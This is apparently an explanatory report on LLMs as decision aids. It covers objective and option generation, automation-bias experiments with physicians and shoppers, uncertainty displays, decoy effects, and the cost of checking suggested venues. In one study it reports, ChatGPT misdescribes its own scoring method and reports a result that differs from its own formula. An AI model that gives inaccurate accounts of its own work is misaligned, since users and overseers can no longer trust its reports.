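The model mostly failed to follow the detailed prompt's instruction to leave out means objectives. Of the 54 scores, 15 were higher with the detailed prompt than with the simple one, and 6 were lower. The researchers got better results for two of the decisions by adding questions that help people think of objectives and then giving the model an expert's critique of its first list. This shortened each list to six objectives and raised the scores for avoiding repetition from 2 and 2.5 to 5. Completeness rose for one decision and fell slightly for the other. Few users could write such a critique.

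Simon and Siebert therefore recommend dividing the work between people and the model:

1. People write their own objectives before they see the model's list, so that it does not limit their thinking. The model writes its list separately.
2. Someone merges the lists. An objective that appears on only one of them stays if it is essential and does not repeat another.
3. The model makes each objective clearer and easier to measure, and a person removes the remaining overlaps.
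4. The decision-makers check that the final set covers what matters to them.

In a worked example about military energy supplies, the researchers started with 9 human objectives and 12 from the model. Merging the two lists left 9 objectives, and removing overlaps left 6. The researchers made up the human list, so the example shows how to use the method but doesn't show how well it works.

### Scoring that changes without warning

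Once the owner has options and objectives, she may ask the chatbot to score the options too. Bohanec, Rajkovič and Rajkovič (2025), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Large Language Models*, tried this with ChatGPT and DeepSeek, using the example of an electric car for up to €35,000. They followed a method called DEX, which describes each option in words such as "low" or "high" and combines these using tables of rules. For example, a rule might set the purchase cost to medium when the price is medium and the registration fee is low.

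The chatbots were most useful at the start. They produced a detailed list of criteria in about a minute, which the researchers think can save days or even weeks of work. They also found real cars and prices online, although some of the data were out of date.

The scoring was less reliable. ChatGPT's model of the decision needed 20 rule tables, but ChatGPT explained that it had instead turned words into numbers and averaged them, with weights of 40, 40 and 20 per cent for the three main groups of criteria. In another session it displayed a formula that should have given 3.2 but reported 3.15. Criteria and rules also changed from one prompt to the next without warning, and a user who read only the final ranking would not have noticed any of these problems.

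These were informal tests that the researchers assessed themselves, and newer models may make fewer such mistakes. The researchers suggest using an LLM to collect criteria and options, then specialised software for the rules and calculations. The café owner could easily do this with a spreadsheet, where the weights stay the same until she changes them.

*LAMDA* describes a more automated approach, in which an LLM turns a written description of a decision into an influence diagram, a map of the choices, uncertain events and outcomes with arrows showing what affects what. The procedure checks the LLM's output and has the LLM regenerate faulty parts. On the researchers' own set of typical risky decisions, this approach led to better decisions than using an LLM alone or asking it to reason step by step. The researchers also applied it to disease control experts' discussions of an imaginary pandemic.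 They still expect people to review and refine the diagram. The café's diagram, for example, could be consistent and still leave out a competitor about to open across the street.

### A procedure for open-ended options

None of these studies tested a complete procedure for checking open-ended options, but their results suggest that such a procedure should include a checklist, a review by someone with local knowledge, a search for missing options and a small trial.

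The checklist states what must be true for the option to work. The evaluators of the moral alternatives asked two questions that suit most decisions. The first is whether the action fits the available resources, the law, the time and the social setting, and the second is whether the other people it depends on would realistically cooperate. The owner can turn these into specific conditions for opening on Friday evenings. Two staff working four hours each at €15 an hour, plus €30 for energy, would cost her €150 an evening. If she earns €6 per customer after ingredients, she needs 25 customers to break even.

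| What must be true | How to find out |
|---|---|
| The lease and licence allow evening opening | Read both documents |
| Two people will work on Fridays | Ask the staff |
| At least 25 extra customers will come | Run a trial |
| Daytime customers will not just come later instead | Compare daytime sales before and during the trial |

An LLM can help write the conditions, but the answers about whether they hold must come from documents, people and events. The owner shouldn't average the answers into a score, because if the lease forbids evening opening, the other answers don't matter.

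The reviewer should know the particular situation as well as the general subject. A waiter may know that the street is empty after six, which the LLM can't take into account because no document records it. Expertise alone is not enough, since the experts in Si and colleagues' study missed many faults when they read only the proposals. The owner can ask the reviewer which condition is most likely to fail and why, instead of asking for a mark out of ten.

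The same person can help find missing options. They should write down their own ideas before seeing the generated list, for the same reason that people should write their own objectives first. The owner can then take each objective and ask which option would serve it best if nothing else mattered. If she wants more free time and every option on the list means more work, she might add closing on Mondays. She should also include making no change as an option, since every suggestion could be worse.

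A small trial can test the conditions that nobody can settle by reading or asking. The owner could open on six Fridays in June, at a cost of no more than €900 plus any wasted food. She should decide in advance what result would persuade her to continue, because she may be tempted to lower the standard afterwards. Curiosity may bring people in at first, so she might count only the last four evenings. If the number of customers typically varies by about eight from one evening to the next, the average of four evenings has a standard error of four (8/√4). An average of 27 would be too close to 25 to settle the question. An average of 35 would be good evidence that evenings can pay in June, though she would still know little about January.

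Some options don't allow a trial. The owner can't try out a ten-year lease on a second café for six weeks, but she could rent a market stall in the same area first. If no smaller version exists, she can talk to people who have already made the same choice. She should include some whose cafés closed, because owners still in business will give her too hopeful a picture.

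## How often bad options change what people choose

An LLM can suggest a nonexistent hotel that nobody chooses, so the share of a model's options that are bad does not measure how often people make bad decisions. Experiments that give people wrong advice come closer to measuring this. They show that people accept much of the advice, especially when nothing on the screen looks wrong. Most of these experiments end when participants choose an option on a screen, so they provide little evidence about whether people would act on their choices.

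### The stages between an error and its harm

A bad option does its full harm only if it gets through five stages.

| Stage | What happens | What can stop a bad option here |
|---|---|---|
| Generated | The model writes it | A prefix tree that blocks invalid names |
| Shown | The decision aid displays it | A lookup in the inventory |
| Believed | The user takes it to be real and workable | A warning, a source or the user's own knowledge |
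| Chosen | The user prefers it to the other options | A better option on the list |
| Acted on | The user books, buys, installs or prescribes it | A failed booking or a colleague's objection |

Let g be the share of requests for which the model writes a bad option. Let s, b, c and a be the shares that get through each later stage, out of those that reached it. The share of requests that end in a harmful action is then

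h = g × s × b × c × a

Suppose 1,000 travellers ask for hotels, and the model puts an invented hotel on 200 of the lists. A lookup removes 150 of these hotels, so 50 travellers see one. Thirty of them believe it exists, and ten of those prefer it to the other hotels. Nine of the ten discover the problem when they try to book, and one sets off without booking. The model put an invented hotel on 20 per cent of the lists, but only 0.1 per cent of the travellers set off for one. The other nine still lost time, and they may have ruled out good hotels because of the invented one.

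People discover different kinds of bad options at different stages. Most invented hotels are caught when the traveller tries to book. A false claim about a step-free entrance can go unnoticed until the traveller arrives, and a patient who takes an unsupported remedy and recovers may never learn that it did nothing. When an agent acts by itself, no person is there to question or reject the option. An invented software package would normally fail to install, but the installation will succeed if an attacker has registered the package's name.

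The invented references in Deloitte's report and South Africa's draft AI policy show that errors can reach published documents. But we can't use such incidents to estimate how often this happens, because nobody counts the errors that readers caught in time or those still unnoticed.

### Recommendations that break a stated condition

People often miss an infeasible option even when the condition it breaks is on the screen beside it. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people read three recommendations each for everyday decisions, such as choosing a flat, buying earbuds or planning an overnight visit to New York. One recommendation met all the stated conditions, and the other two each broke one. For example, a person needed a smart lock installed within a week, and the assistant proposed one that would take two weeks to arrive. Everything the assistant wrote about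 the products matched its sources, so the error was in recommending an option that broke a condition.

Half the participants first answered two questions about their preferences, similar to those many assistants now ask before recommending anything. All participants then either marked the parts of the recommendation they wanted changed or accepted it as it was. Nobody bought a lock, so the experiment measures belief and choice but not action.

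| | Without questions | With questions |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct recommendation unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a recommendation that broke a condition unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Later reported having noticed the broken condition | 50% | 40% |
| Average time spent reading a recommendation | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |

All the differences except the one in noticing were statistically significant. The questions raised acceptance of good and bad recommendations by similar amounts (15 and 13 points), so they did not make people better at telling the two apart. Asking questions is still useful because the answers help an assistant suit its recommendation to the person, but these results mean that a user's satisfaction is weak evidence that a recommendation is sound.

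The questions had the largest effect on the parts of the decision they covered. People accepted the whole recommendation 60 per cent of the time when the error was in a part that a question had covered, compared with 43 per cent when it was elsewhere. Someone who has just told the assistant that she will fit the lock herself may assume that it has accounted for everything to do with installation, including the deadline.

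People who had not noticed the broken condition accepted the faulty part 92 per cent of the time. Those who said they had only suspected that something was wrong accepted it 90 per cent of the time, while those who had noticed the specific problem accepted it 24 per cent of the time. People reported what they had noticed after the researchers had explained the errors, so some may have claimed to notice more than they did. Even so, vague doubt seems to protect people very little. A general notice that "AI can make mistakes" may have the same weakness, although the experiment did not test one.

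Errors that people can find only by opening a source probably go unnoticed more often than other errors. In a pilot study with 21 people, Zheng and colleagues gave each person one recommendation that broke a condition and one with a factual error that contradicted its source. Six people found the broken condition and only one found the factual error. The researchers left factual errors out of the main experiment because so few people would have caught them.

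### Wrong facts about real options

*Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice* (Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues, 2023) tested what happens when the options are real but the model gets a fact about one of them wrong. The researchers asked 90 people in the United States to choose between two cars for a delivery business, five times in a row. The better car was the one with more cargo space for its length. Some people used an ordinary search engine and others a search tool built on GPT-3.5.

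The researchers included a 2020 Toyota 4Runner in the last pair because the model tended to give its cargo space with the rear seats up instead of folded down. On the first four pairs, the two groups did about equally well. Users of the LLM tool chose correctly 95.3 per cent of the time, and users of the search engine did so 92.3 per cent of the time. On the last pair, 93 per cent of the search engine's users chose correctly (95 per cent interval 76 to 98), but only 47 per cent of the LLM tool's users did (34 to 61).

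People chose according to the answer they received. The 24 of 51 people who chose correctly had all received the right figure. No one who received a wrong figure asked about it again, although it was very small for such a large car. The two groups later rated their tools about equally reliable, so the LLM users seem not to have noticed the errors.

The overall effect depends on how often the model makes such an error. If one comparison in twenty were like the last one, average accuracy would fall by about 2 percentage points (0.05 × 46). The LLM tool also cut the time per decision from 3.4 minutes to 1.6, and some shoppers would accept that loss of accuracy to save time on a small purchase. GPT-3.5 is an old model and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes of this kind, but the experiment is still evidence of what people do when one occurs.

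### Wrong advice to professionals

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion despite available evidence against it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. The 44 physicians had all taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations as well as ordinary references. For half the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

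| Measure | All advice correct | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These averages include the three cases in which both groups received correct advice, so the effect of a wrong recommendation was probably about twice as large. It may have been larger still for the physicians who read a wrong recommendation, because only about 70 per cent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

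The trial compared wrong advice with right advice, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better without any. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of tutoring decisions, included a group who saw no AI suggestions. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestions made the wrong decision significantly more often than that group. Online participants followed wrong suggestions more than tutors did.

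Expertise also reduced the effect in a mammogram study by Dratsch and colleagues, which *Augmentation or erosion?* reviews. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 images with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions lowered the share of correct ratings from 79.7 to 19.8 per cent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 per cent among very experienced ones. The researchers had prepared the suggestions themselves, so the figures show how people respond to apparent machine advice, not how often a real product misleads radiologists.

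In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, lists of possible diagnoses from an LLM helped less experienced physicians but not specialists, and biased output greatly reduced the benefit. The people who gain most from an LLM's options may therefore be least able to notice a bad one.

Evidence from ordinary practice looks more reassuring. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial in which some physicians received material from a chatbot before seeing their patients. The researchers could not distinguish these physicians' notes from those of physicians without the chatbot, and found no significant differences in diagnoses, tests or treatment plans. They consider this compelling evidence that the physicians did not simply adopt the chatbot's assessments. But the trial did not plant errors, so it can't show how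 the physicians would have responded to a plausible but wrong assessment. Comparing whole groups of notes could also miss a few harmful cases.

### When the expert has already decided

Some studies record the expert's answer before showing the AI's advice, so that they can count how often experts change their answers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) did this with pathologists' estimates from tissue samples, using an AI system that was not an LLM. In 560 assessments with AI support, the experts switched to the AI's side of a 25 per cent threshold 67 times. Of these switches, 29 corrected a mistake and 38 replaced a correct judgement with a wrong one. The paper therefore gives an automation bias rate of about 7 per cent (38 out of 560). Time pressure did not change how often this happened, but it seemed to make the resulting errors larger.

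The 7 per cent rate can't be compared directly with the much larger effects in the mammogram study, because the denominators differ. Wrong advice can change a correct judgement to a wrong one only when the expert is right and the AI is wrong, and the 560 assessments include many in which the AI was right or agreed with the expert. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to calculate the rate both across all assessments and across only those where the expert was right and the AI wrong. In that study, 46 physicians each answered 16 dermatology questions and could change their answers after seeing an LLM's answer with its sources.

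| What the physicians did | Cases | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Changed a right answer to a wrong one, out of all decisions | 23 of 736 | 3% |
| Gave up a right answer, when the LLM was wrong | 17 of 48 | 35% |
| Adopted the LLM's right answer, when they had been wrong | 110 of 171 | 64% |

A hospital can use the first rate to estimate how many decisions the tool will spoil, provided that its cases resemble these questions. The second rate is a better measure of how well physicians resist bad advice, because it does not fall when the LLM is right more often. Overall, the physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 per cent. The errors were the LLM's own rather than planted by the researchers, so the balance of benefit and harm is more realistic than in the Pakistani trial. Both studies used written questions, not real patients.

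One proposed safeguard against automation bias is to have people decide before they see the advice, so they have something to compare it with. Every physician in this study decided first, but when the LLM disagreed and was wrong, they still gave up a third of their right answers. The study had no group that saw the LLM's answer straight away, so it can't show how many more the physicians would have lost without this step. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which designs that encouraged deliberation reduced overreliance, although people liked them less. A developer who judges a decision aid by user ratings might therefore remove such a step.

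### Links to sources

Chanda and colleagues also asked the physicians whether each source the LLM cited supported its answer. The physicians' ratings were closely related to what they did next.

| | At least one source seemed to support the LLM | No source seemed to support it |
|---|---|---|
| Adopted the LLM's right answer, when they had been wrong | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
| Kept their own right answer, when the LLM was wrong | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |

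When the LLM was wrong and no source seemed to support it, the physicians almost always kept their own answer. When a source seemed to support the wrong answer, they abandoned their own answer in 15 of 23 cases. Sources were still useful overall, since the LLM was right on 92.9 per cent of the questions for which most raters found support and on 65.8 per cent of the others. The danger lies in the less common cases where a genuine, relevant source appears to support a wrong conclusion.

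The researchers did not assign the level of support at random, so it may not have caused the physicians' decisions. A physician who found the LLM's answer convincing may have read the source more generously, despite instructions to rate the support independently of the answer. The interval for the 8 of 23 is also wide, from 17 to 53 per cent. Zheng and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Kim and colleagues in which sources helped people reject wrong answers, while explanations increased reliance on the LLM. Both sources and explanations made people less willing to ask follow-up questions.

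These findings are compatible if sources help mainly when people can see that a source doesn't match the claim. A link to a hotel's own page quickly exposes a false price because the page shows a different one. A long clinical guideline on the right disease is harder to check against a recommendation, and a busy reader may take the link's presence as confirmation. Links also don't help people who ignore them, and in Zheng and colleagues' experiment, participants opened a source for only 46 per cent of recommendations without the preliminary questions and 37 per cent with them, a difference that could be due to chance.

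### Displays of uncertainty

A warning can work well when it marks the mistake. In a second experiment, with 120 people and the older model GPT-3, Spatharioti and colleagues coloured a measurement red if the model had given it a probability of 50 per cent or less. On a pair of cars for which the model's first answer was usually wrong, 26 per cent of people chose correctly without colours, 53 per cent with red highlights, and 58 per cent with red for low confidence and green for high.

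The improvement came mainly from people who saw the red figure and asked again. The second answer was better because the researchers had given the model the true measurements for every query except the first one about that pair of cars. A real model might repeat its mistake, and asking again would then make people more confident in the wrong answer. Over 40 per cent of those who saw the colours still chose the wrong car.

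*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings on professionals. 72 physicians with AI training diagnosed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half the physicians also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light based on ratings by three LLMs from different families. Their reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher than those of the physicians who saw only the advice (95 per cent interval 1.4 to 13.9). The trial tested the two cues together, so it is unclear whether the benchmark figure helped. The traffic light is more likely to have mattered, since only it could distinguish the wrong recommendations from the right ones.

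More detailed warnings are not necessarily better. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) asked 192 people without medical jobs to answer eight hard medical questions, each with two possible answers. Everyone saw the same explanations from GPT-4o mini, half of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. The study compared three ways of showing the model's uncertainty against not showing it.

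| What people saw | Agreed with the model | Searched the web | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 67.4% | 34.2% | 65.7% |
| One score for the whole answer | 65.7% | No significant change | 61.7% |
| A score for each step of the reasoning | 66.9% | 24.7% | 64.6% |
| A colour for each word | 73.0% | No significant change | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed how many questions people got right. Colouring each word made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Scores for each reasoning step led people to search the web less and click fewer links, though the published click figures are inconsistent. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram of steps was clear enough for people to judge the answer without looking elsewhere. Relying on the diagram would be a poor substitute for checking, because the same model produced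 both the scores and the answer.

In every group, people agreed with about half of the model's wrong answers. Random guessing between the two possible answers would produce the same rate, so this figure alone does not show that the model misled them. The three displays also differed in more than level of detail. They used different methods to estimate uncertainty and showed it in different forms: a progress bar, a diagram and a set of colours. A clearer display of word-level uncertainty might have had a different effect.

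These results probably differ for two reasons. In the car experiment, the researchers made sure that the red figures were wrong and that participants could get a better answer by asking one more question. Villavicencio and colleagues deliberately left the model's uncertainty scores unchanged, including the overconfident ones, and their questions were hard to settle even with a search engine. One participant reported searching the web carefully and feeling very confident, but got only half the questions right. A developer should therefore test whether a warning distinguishes bad options from good ones before working on how it looks, and should give the user something useful to do when it appears, such as a button that opens the hotel's own page.

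The wording of a warning also matters. Villavicencio and colleagues cite an earlier finding that the phrase "I'm not sure, but" reduced people's reliance on wrong answers more than an impersonal statement of uncertainty did. They also cite work in which a plain statement of an LLM's limitations reduced excessive trust.

People can learn when to trust an adviser if they find out how its advice turned out. In the first experiment of *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), participants learned the right answer after each question and adjusted their reliance to the LLM's accuracy within a few rounds. The paper notes that such feedback may be unusual, because the results of financial, dietary or career advice can take a long time to appear. A traveller quickly learns that a hotel doesn't exist, but someone on an unsupported diet may not get a clear result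 for years.

### After an option disappears

Removing a bad option does not always remove its influence. Hedgcock, Rao and Chen (2009), in *Could Ralph Nader's Entrance and Exit Have Helped Al Gore?*, studied this with phantom decoys, which are unavailable options that can shift people's choices among the available ones. Each experiment had three options: the decoy, a target that resembled it, and a rival with different strengths. One group learned at the start that the decoy was unavailable. Another considered all three options as real possibilities before learning that the decoy was gone. Both groups then chose between the target and the rival.

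The table shows how often people finally chose the target.

| Options | People | Decoy compared with target | Decoy unavailable from the start | Decoy withdrawn later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential candidates | 113 | Better on one or both qualities | 19% | 39% |
| Beers | 61 | Same price, lower quality | 68% | 87% |
| Beers | 61 | Higher price, higher quality | 61% | 87% |
| Health plans, cruises, homes and cars | 48 | Better on one or both qualities | 34% | 50% |
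| Presidential candidates | 118 | Better | 39% | 58% |
| Beers | 109 | Lower price, same quality | 45% | 64% |

The target gained between 16 and 26 percentage points, and each gain was statistically significant. The samples were small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. For the last experiment, the usual formula gives a 95 per cent interval of about 1 to 37 points. In the second experiment with candidates, some people only thought about the three options before the decoy disappeared, and 54 per cent of them then chose the target. That was not significantly different from the 60 per cent among those who had made an actual choice.

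In the last experiment, the target's gain came from people who had first chosen the decoy. The target was a beer with a quality rating of 74 at $6.50, and the rival had a rating of 63 at $4.40. The decoy had the same quality as the target but sold for $6.00, so it was the better buy of the two, and 76 per cent of people chose it when it was available. When it was no longer available, 79 per cent of those people moved to the target. None of the 11 people who had first chosen the rival changed their minds.

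Researchers have proposed several explanations for effects of this kind:

- **A change in weights.** Choosing a high-quality beer makes quality seem more important, and this favours the other high-quality beer.
- **Similarity.** People look for the nearest substitute for what they have lost.
- **A change in perceived values.** The decoy becomes the standard of comparison, so the target's price no longer seems so high. People also dislike losses more than they like equal gains, which could make the rival's lower quality stand out.
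- **Justification.** People choose the target for some other reason and afterwards claim that quality mattered to them.

Hedgcock and colleagues tested these explanations by asking people to rate their reasons on 11-point scales. The group that knew from the start rated price and quality about equally important. The other group rated quality 1.5 points more important than price, and also saw their final choice as more similar to the decoy. After controlling for these two differences, the effect of the withdrawal was no longer statistically significant. The target did not seem any cheaper to people after the decoy was withdrawn, which counts against a change in perceived values. But the researchers could not completely rule out loss aversion, and justification also remains possible because people answered the questions after choosing.

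In earlier experiments with a similar design, by Pettibone and Wedell (2000), people examined three options and then learned that one was unavailable. Here too, the option similar to the unavailable one was chosen more often. According to Hedgcock and colleagues, Pettibone and Wedell suspected that people were substituting the most similar option. They found no support for the idea that people avoid this option because they can't justify taking second best.

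A small change in weights can reverse a decision. Suppose a traveller scores Hotel A 8 out of 10 for location and 5 for price, and Hotel B 3 for location and 9 for price. If location has a weight of 0.4 and price 0.6, A scores 6.2 and B scores 6.6, so she should book B. If an invented hotel next to the station makes location seem more important and she gives each a weight of 0.5, A scores 6.5 and B scores 6.0, so she chooses A even though her needs have not changed.

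Screening can have the opposite effect. In the earlier example with four hotels, the traveller had already ruled out the hotel most like the phantom, so that hotel gained nothing when the phantom disappeared. In the decoy experiments, people had to choose between two options, and the target was still one of them. The direction of the bias may therefore depend on whether the similar option is still being considered.

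Applying these results to options written by an LLM is an inference. The participants were students making imaginary choices, and the researchers deliberately gave neutral reasons for the withdrawal, such as a shop having forgotten to order a beer. A traveller who learns that an LLM made up a hotel may distrust the rest of the list, including a real hotel with a similar description. That distrust could weaken or even reverse the shift towards the similar option.

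If the effect does carry over, the timing of a check matters. In the last beer experiment, 45 per cent of people chose the target when they knew from the start that the decoy was unavailable, close to the 42 per cent in an earlier group of 33 who never saw the decoy. In other studies, though, decoys have influenced people who knew from the start that they couldn't have them, so it is safer to remove an invented hotel before anyone sees the list than to cross it out afterwards. If the traveller has already seen it, she can go back to the weights she wrote down before reading the list, or compare A and B again, ignoring the third hotel.

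## Choosing and ordering the checks: a worked example

Checking every option before anyone sees the list is safest, but checks take time and sometimes give wrong results. In this example, a charity needs a room for 40 people on 12 March, with step-free access and for no more than €600, and its organiser asks an LLM for ten venues. The numbers are illustrative unless sourced, and an organisation should replace them with its own.

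A venue counts as defective here if it doesn't exist, breaks one of the conditions, or comes with an unsupported claim that matters to the choice. Suppose 15 per cent of the venues the model suggests are defective.

### The risk in the whole list

A list of ten then contains 1.5 defective venues on average. If d is the share of defective options, n is the length of the list and errors are independent, the chance that the list contains at least one is

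1 − (1 − d)ⁿ = 1 − 0.85¹⁰ ≈ 80%

A rate of 15 per cent is plausible. In *Large language models create an uneven informational layer over cities*, Chen, Weng and Moro (2026) asked five models for ten restaurants in each of 304 US neighbourhoods, for 320 invented users. On average, 31.1 per cent of the names matched no real local restaurant. The rate was 24.3 per cent for GPT-6 Luna and 23.5 per cent for Gemini 3.8 Flash, and web search lowered GPT-6 Luna's rate significantly in only two of the five cities. But the researchers counted each different name once, no matter how many lists it appeared on. If real restaurants appear on more lists than invented ones, the invented share of a typical list is lower than these figures.

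The rates also varied widely between neighbourhoods, so errors on the same list are not independent. Suppose the charity's requests are split equally between city centres, where 5 per cent of suggestions are defective, and outer districts, where 25 per cent are. The average is still 15 per cent, but the chance of at least one defective venue is 40 per cent for a central list and 94 per cent for an outer one, or 67 per cent overall. The charity would get fewer lists with defective venues than the formula predicts, but those lists would contain more defective venues on average.

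### Why defective options may rank first

The organiser will book only one venue, so the risk depends on which one she ranks first. If a defective venue is w times as likely as a sound one to come first, its share of first choices in a long list is

wd / (wd + 1 − d)

With w = 2, this is 0.30/(0.30 + 0.85), or 26 per cent. For lists of exactly ten, the average is about 24 per cent.

Invented venues may have this advantage because they don't have to cover a city-centre rent or respect any other real limit.

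Random errors also make bad options more likely to be chosen. *Valuing Winners* (2026) describes the optimizer's curse, which Smith and Winkler introduced in 2006: the estimated values of the alternatives people select tend to be too high. Suppose ten rooms all cost €500, but the listed prices contain random errors with a standard deviation of €50. The room that looks cheapest will typically appear to cost about €423, even though the errors average zero. Venues with larger errors are more likely to rank first. Suppose real and invented venues have the same average score, but the standard deviation is 1 for real venues and 1.5 for invented ones. An invented venue is then about four times as likely to score more than 2 points above average (9.1 per cent against 2.3).

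The value w = 2 is an assumption. A model might put famous venues first and invented ones last, which would make w less than 1. A developer can estimate w by comparing how often defective and sound options come first in past lists.

### What one check achieves

Suppose a check catches 90 per cent of defective venues and wrongly rejects 5 per cent of sound ones. Out of 2,000 suggestions, 300 are defective and 1,700 are sound. The check passes 30 of the defective venues and 1,615 of the sound ones, so 30 of the 1,645 that pass are defective, or 1.8 per cent. If c is the share of defective options that the check catches and f the share of sound ones that it wrongly rejects, then

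defective share after the check = d(1 − c) / [d(1 − c) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

If defective venues are still twice as likely to come first, the 30 count double, and their share of first choices is 60/(60 + 1,615), or 3.6 per cent. The table shows how much this share depends on how strongly defective venues are favoured.

| Ranking advantage of a defective venue (w) | Defective first choices, no check | Defective first choices, with the check |
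|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8.1% | 0.9% |
| 1 | 15.0% | 1.8% |
| 2 | 26.1% | 3.6% |
| 4 | 41.4% | 6.9% |

With independent errors, the share of lists that show at least one defective venue falls from 80 to 14 per cent.

The check also rejects 355 venues, 85 of which are sound. Although it wrongly rejects only 5 per cent of sound venues, 24 per cent of its rejections are therefore wrong. Small differences in how a program reads a name can cause such errors. In a test in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?* (2026), a program could fail to match "Dell XPS 13" to the catalogue when the name appeared in ordinary text, but accept the same laptop when the model selected it by name.

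Real checks can come close to these figures. Ravikumar's LLM judge caught 89 per cent of the items that were missing from the catalogue and wrongly rejected 12 per cent of the others, but it did not have to check availability, size or access.

### When a second check adds little

If two independent checks each miss 10 per cent of defective venues, both miss only 1 per cent. If they rely on the same outdated web page, the second may miss exactly the same venues as the first. If m is the share that each check misses and ρ is the correlation between their misses, the share that both miss is

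m² + ρm(1 − m)

This gives 1 per cent when ρ = 0 and 10 per cent when ρ = 1.

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) reports such correlations among LLMs that judged which of two answers was better. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 were each right 91 to 93 per cent of the time on one benchmark, but their errors had an average correlation of 0.56. They made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If two venue checks had this correlation and each missed 10 per cent of problems, 6 per cent of problems would get past both.

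Adding more judges has a similar limit. With n judges and an average correlation of ρ, the votes contain as much information as

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. A group of ten judges, made from five smaller models with two prompts each, had a correlation of 0.21 and was worth about 3.5 independent judges. This number describes how precisely the votes measure an average error rate. It does not predict how often the majority is right, and the three large models had a more accurate majority vote than a mixed group of eleven whose errors were less correlated.

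Switching to another kind of program may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that LLM judges repeated nearly all the decision model Jev's confident errors. The study could not identify the cause. For the charity, a phone call to the caretaker is a better second check than another model, because the caretaker can see the entrance.

Different models overlook the same options, as well as making the same errors. Chen and colleagues (not the Trip+ team) also gave the models 100 real restaurants per neighbourhood to choose from. The models then invented almost no names, but 18.8 per cent of the restaurants were never recommended by any model to any user. The figure would have been 2.0 per cent if the models had overlooked restaurants independently. The organiser should therefore check a local directory for venues the models missed, even if she has asked several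 models.

### Which check to run first

A venue that fails one check doesn't need the others, so the order affects the cost. Paranjape, Mandal and Sun (2026), in *Optimality of Sequential Filtering Under Independent Cost and Selectivity Models*, prove a simple rule: divide each check's cost by the share of options it rejects, and start with the lowest result. To see why, let checks A and B cost c_A and c_B and pass shares p_A and p_B. Running A first costs c_A + p_A·c_B on average, and running B first costs c_B + p_B·c_A. A should go first if

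c_A / (1 − p_A) ≤ c_B / (1 − p_B)

With more than two checks, swapping neighbouring checks until this holds for every pair gives the order that takes the least work. In the table, the organiser splits her check into three parts.

| Check | Minutes per venue | Share rejected | Minutes ÷ share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the venue in a directory | 1 | 6% | 17 |
| Ask the venue about the date, capacity and price | 5 | 8% | 63 |
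| Confirm step-free access from recent photographs or a survey | 4 | 5% | 80 |

In this order, checking a venue takes 1 + 0.94 × 5 + 0.94 × 0.92 × 4, or about 9.2 minutes on average. Checking access before availability would add only about four seconds, because most venues pass every check. The order matters more if 12 March is a popular date and half the venues are full. In that case, checking a venue takes an average of 7.6 minutes if availability comes second, and 9.2 if the quickest checks come first.

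The proof assumes that the checks are independent and that the effort and pass rate of each check stay the same. *Ordering Selection Operators Using the Minmax Regret Rule* (2015), a paper on databases, describes the ordering problem as solved only when these values are known exactly. Practical limits can also override the rule. The organiser may need the directory to find a phone number before she can call, and one call could answer all her questions about the room, including access. If the model chose from a directory, she can skip the lookup and only confirm that the entry is current.

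The order of the checks doesn't change which venues pass, unless the facts change in the meantime. *LiveGeo* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 149 tasks, such as finding a restaurant for a group, in six simulated cities. On average, the models succeeded 19.1 per cent of the time when nothing changed, 5.7 per cent when events affected the task, and 4.0 per cent when unrelated events happened too. They did most of their searching early, and after an important change only about a fifth of attempts included a search aimed at what had changed. This is another reason to ask about 12 March again just before paying.

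### How many venues to check

Under the assumptions above, 82 per cent of venues pass. If ranking is unrelated to defects, working down the list until one venue passes takes about 1.2 checks on average (1/0.82). If defective venues are twice as likely to rank first, the average is about 1.4.

| Procedure | Venues checked, on average | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check all ten | 10 | 92 minutes |
| Work down the ranking until three pass | 3.6 | 33 minutes |
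| Work down the ranking until one passes | 1.2 | 11 minutes |

Checking all ten venues does not make the first choice safer if the ranking stays the same, because the highest-ranked venue that passes is the same either way. The 3.6 per cent risk therefore applies to both procedures.

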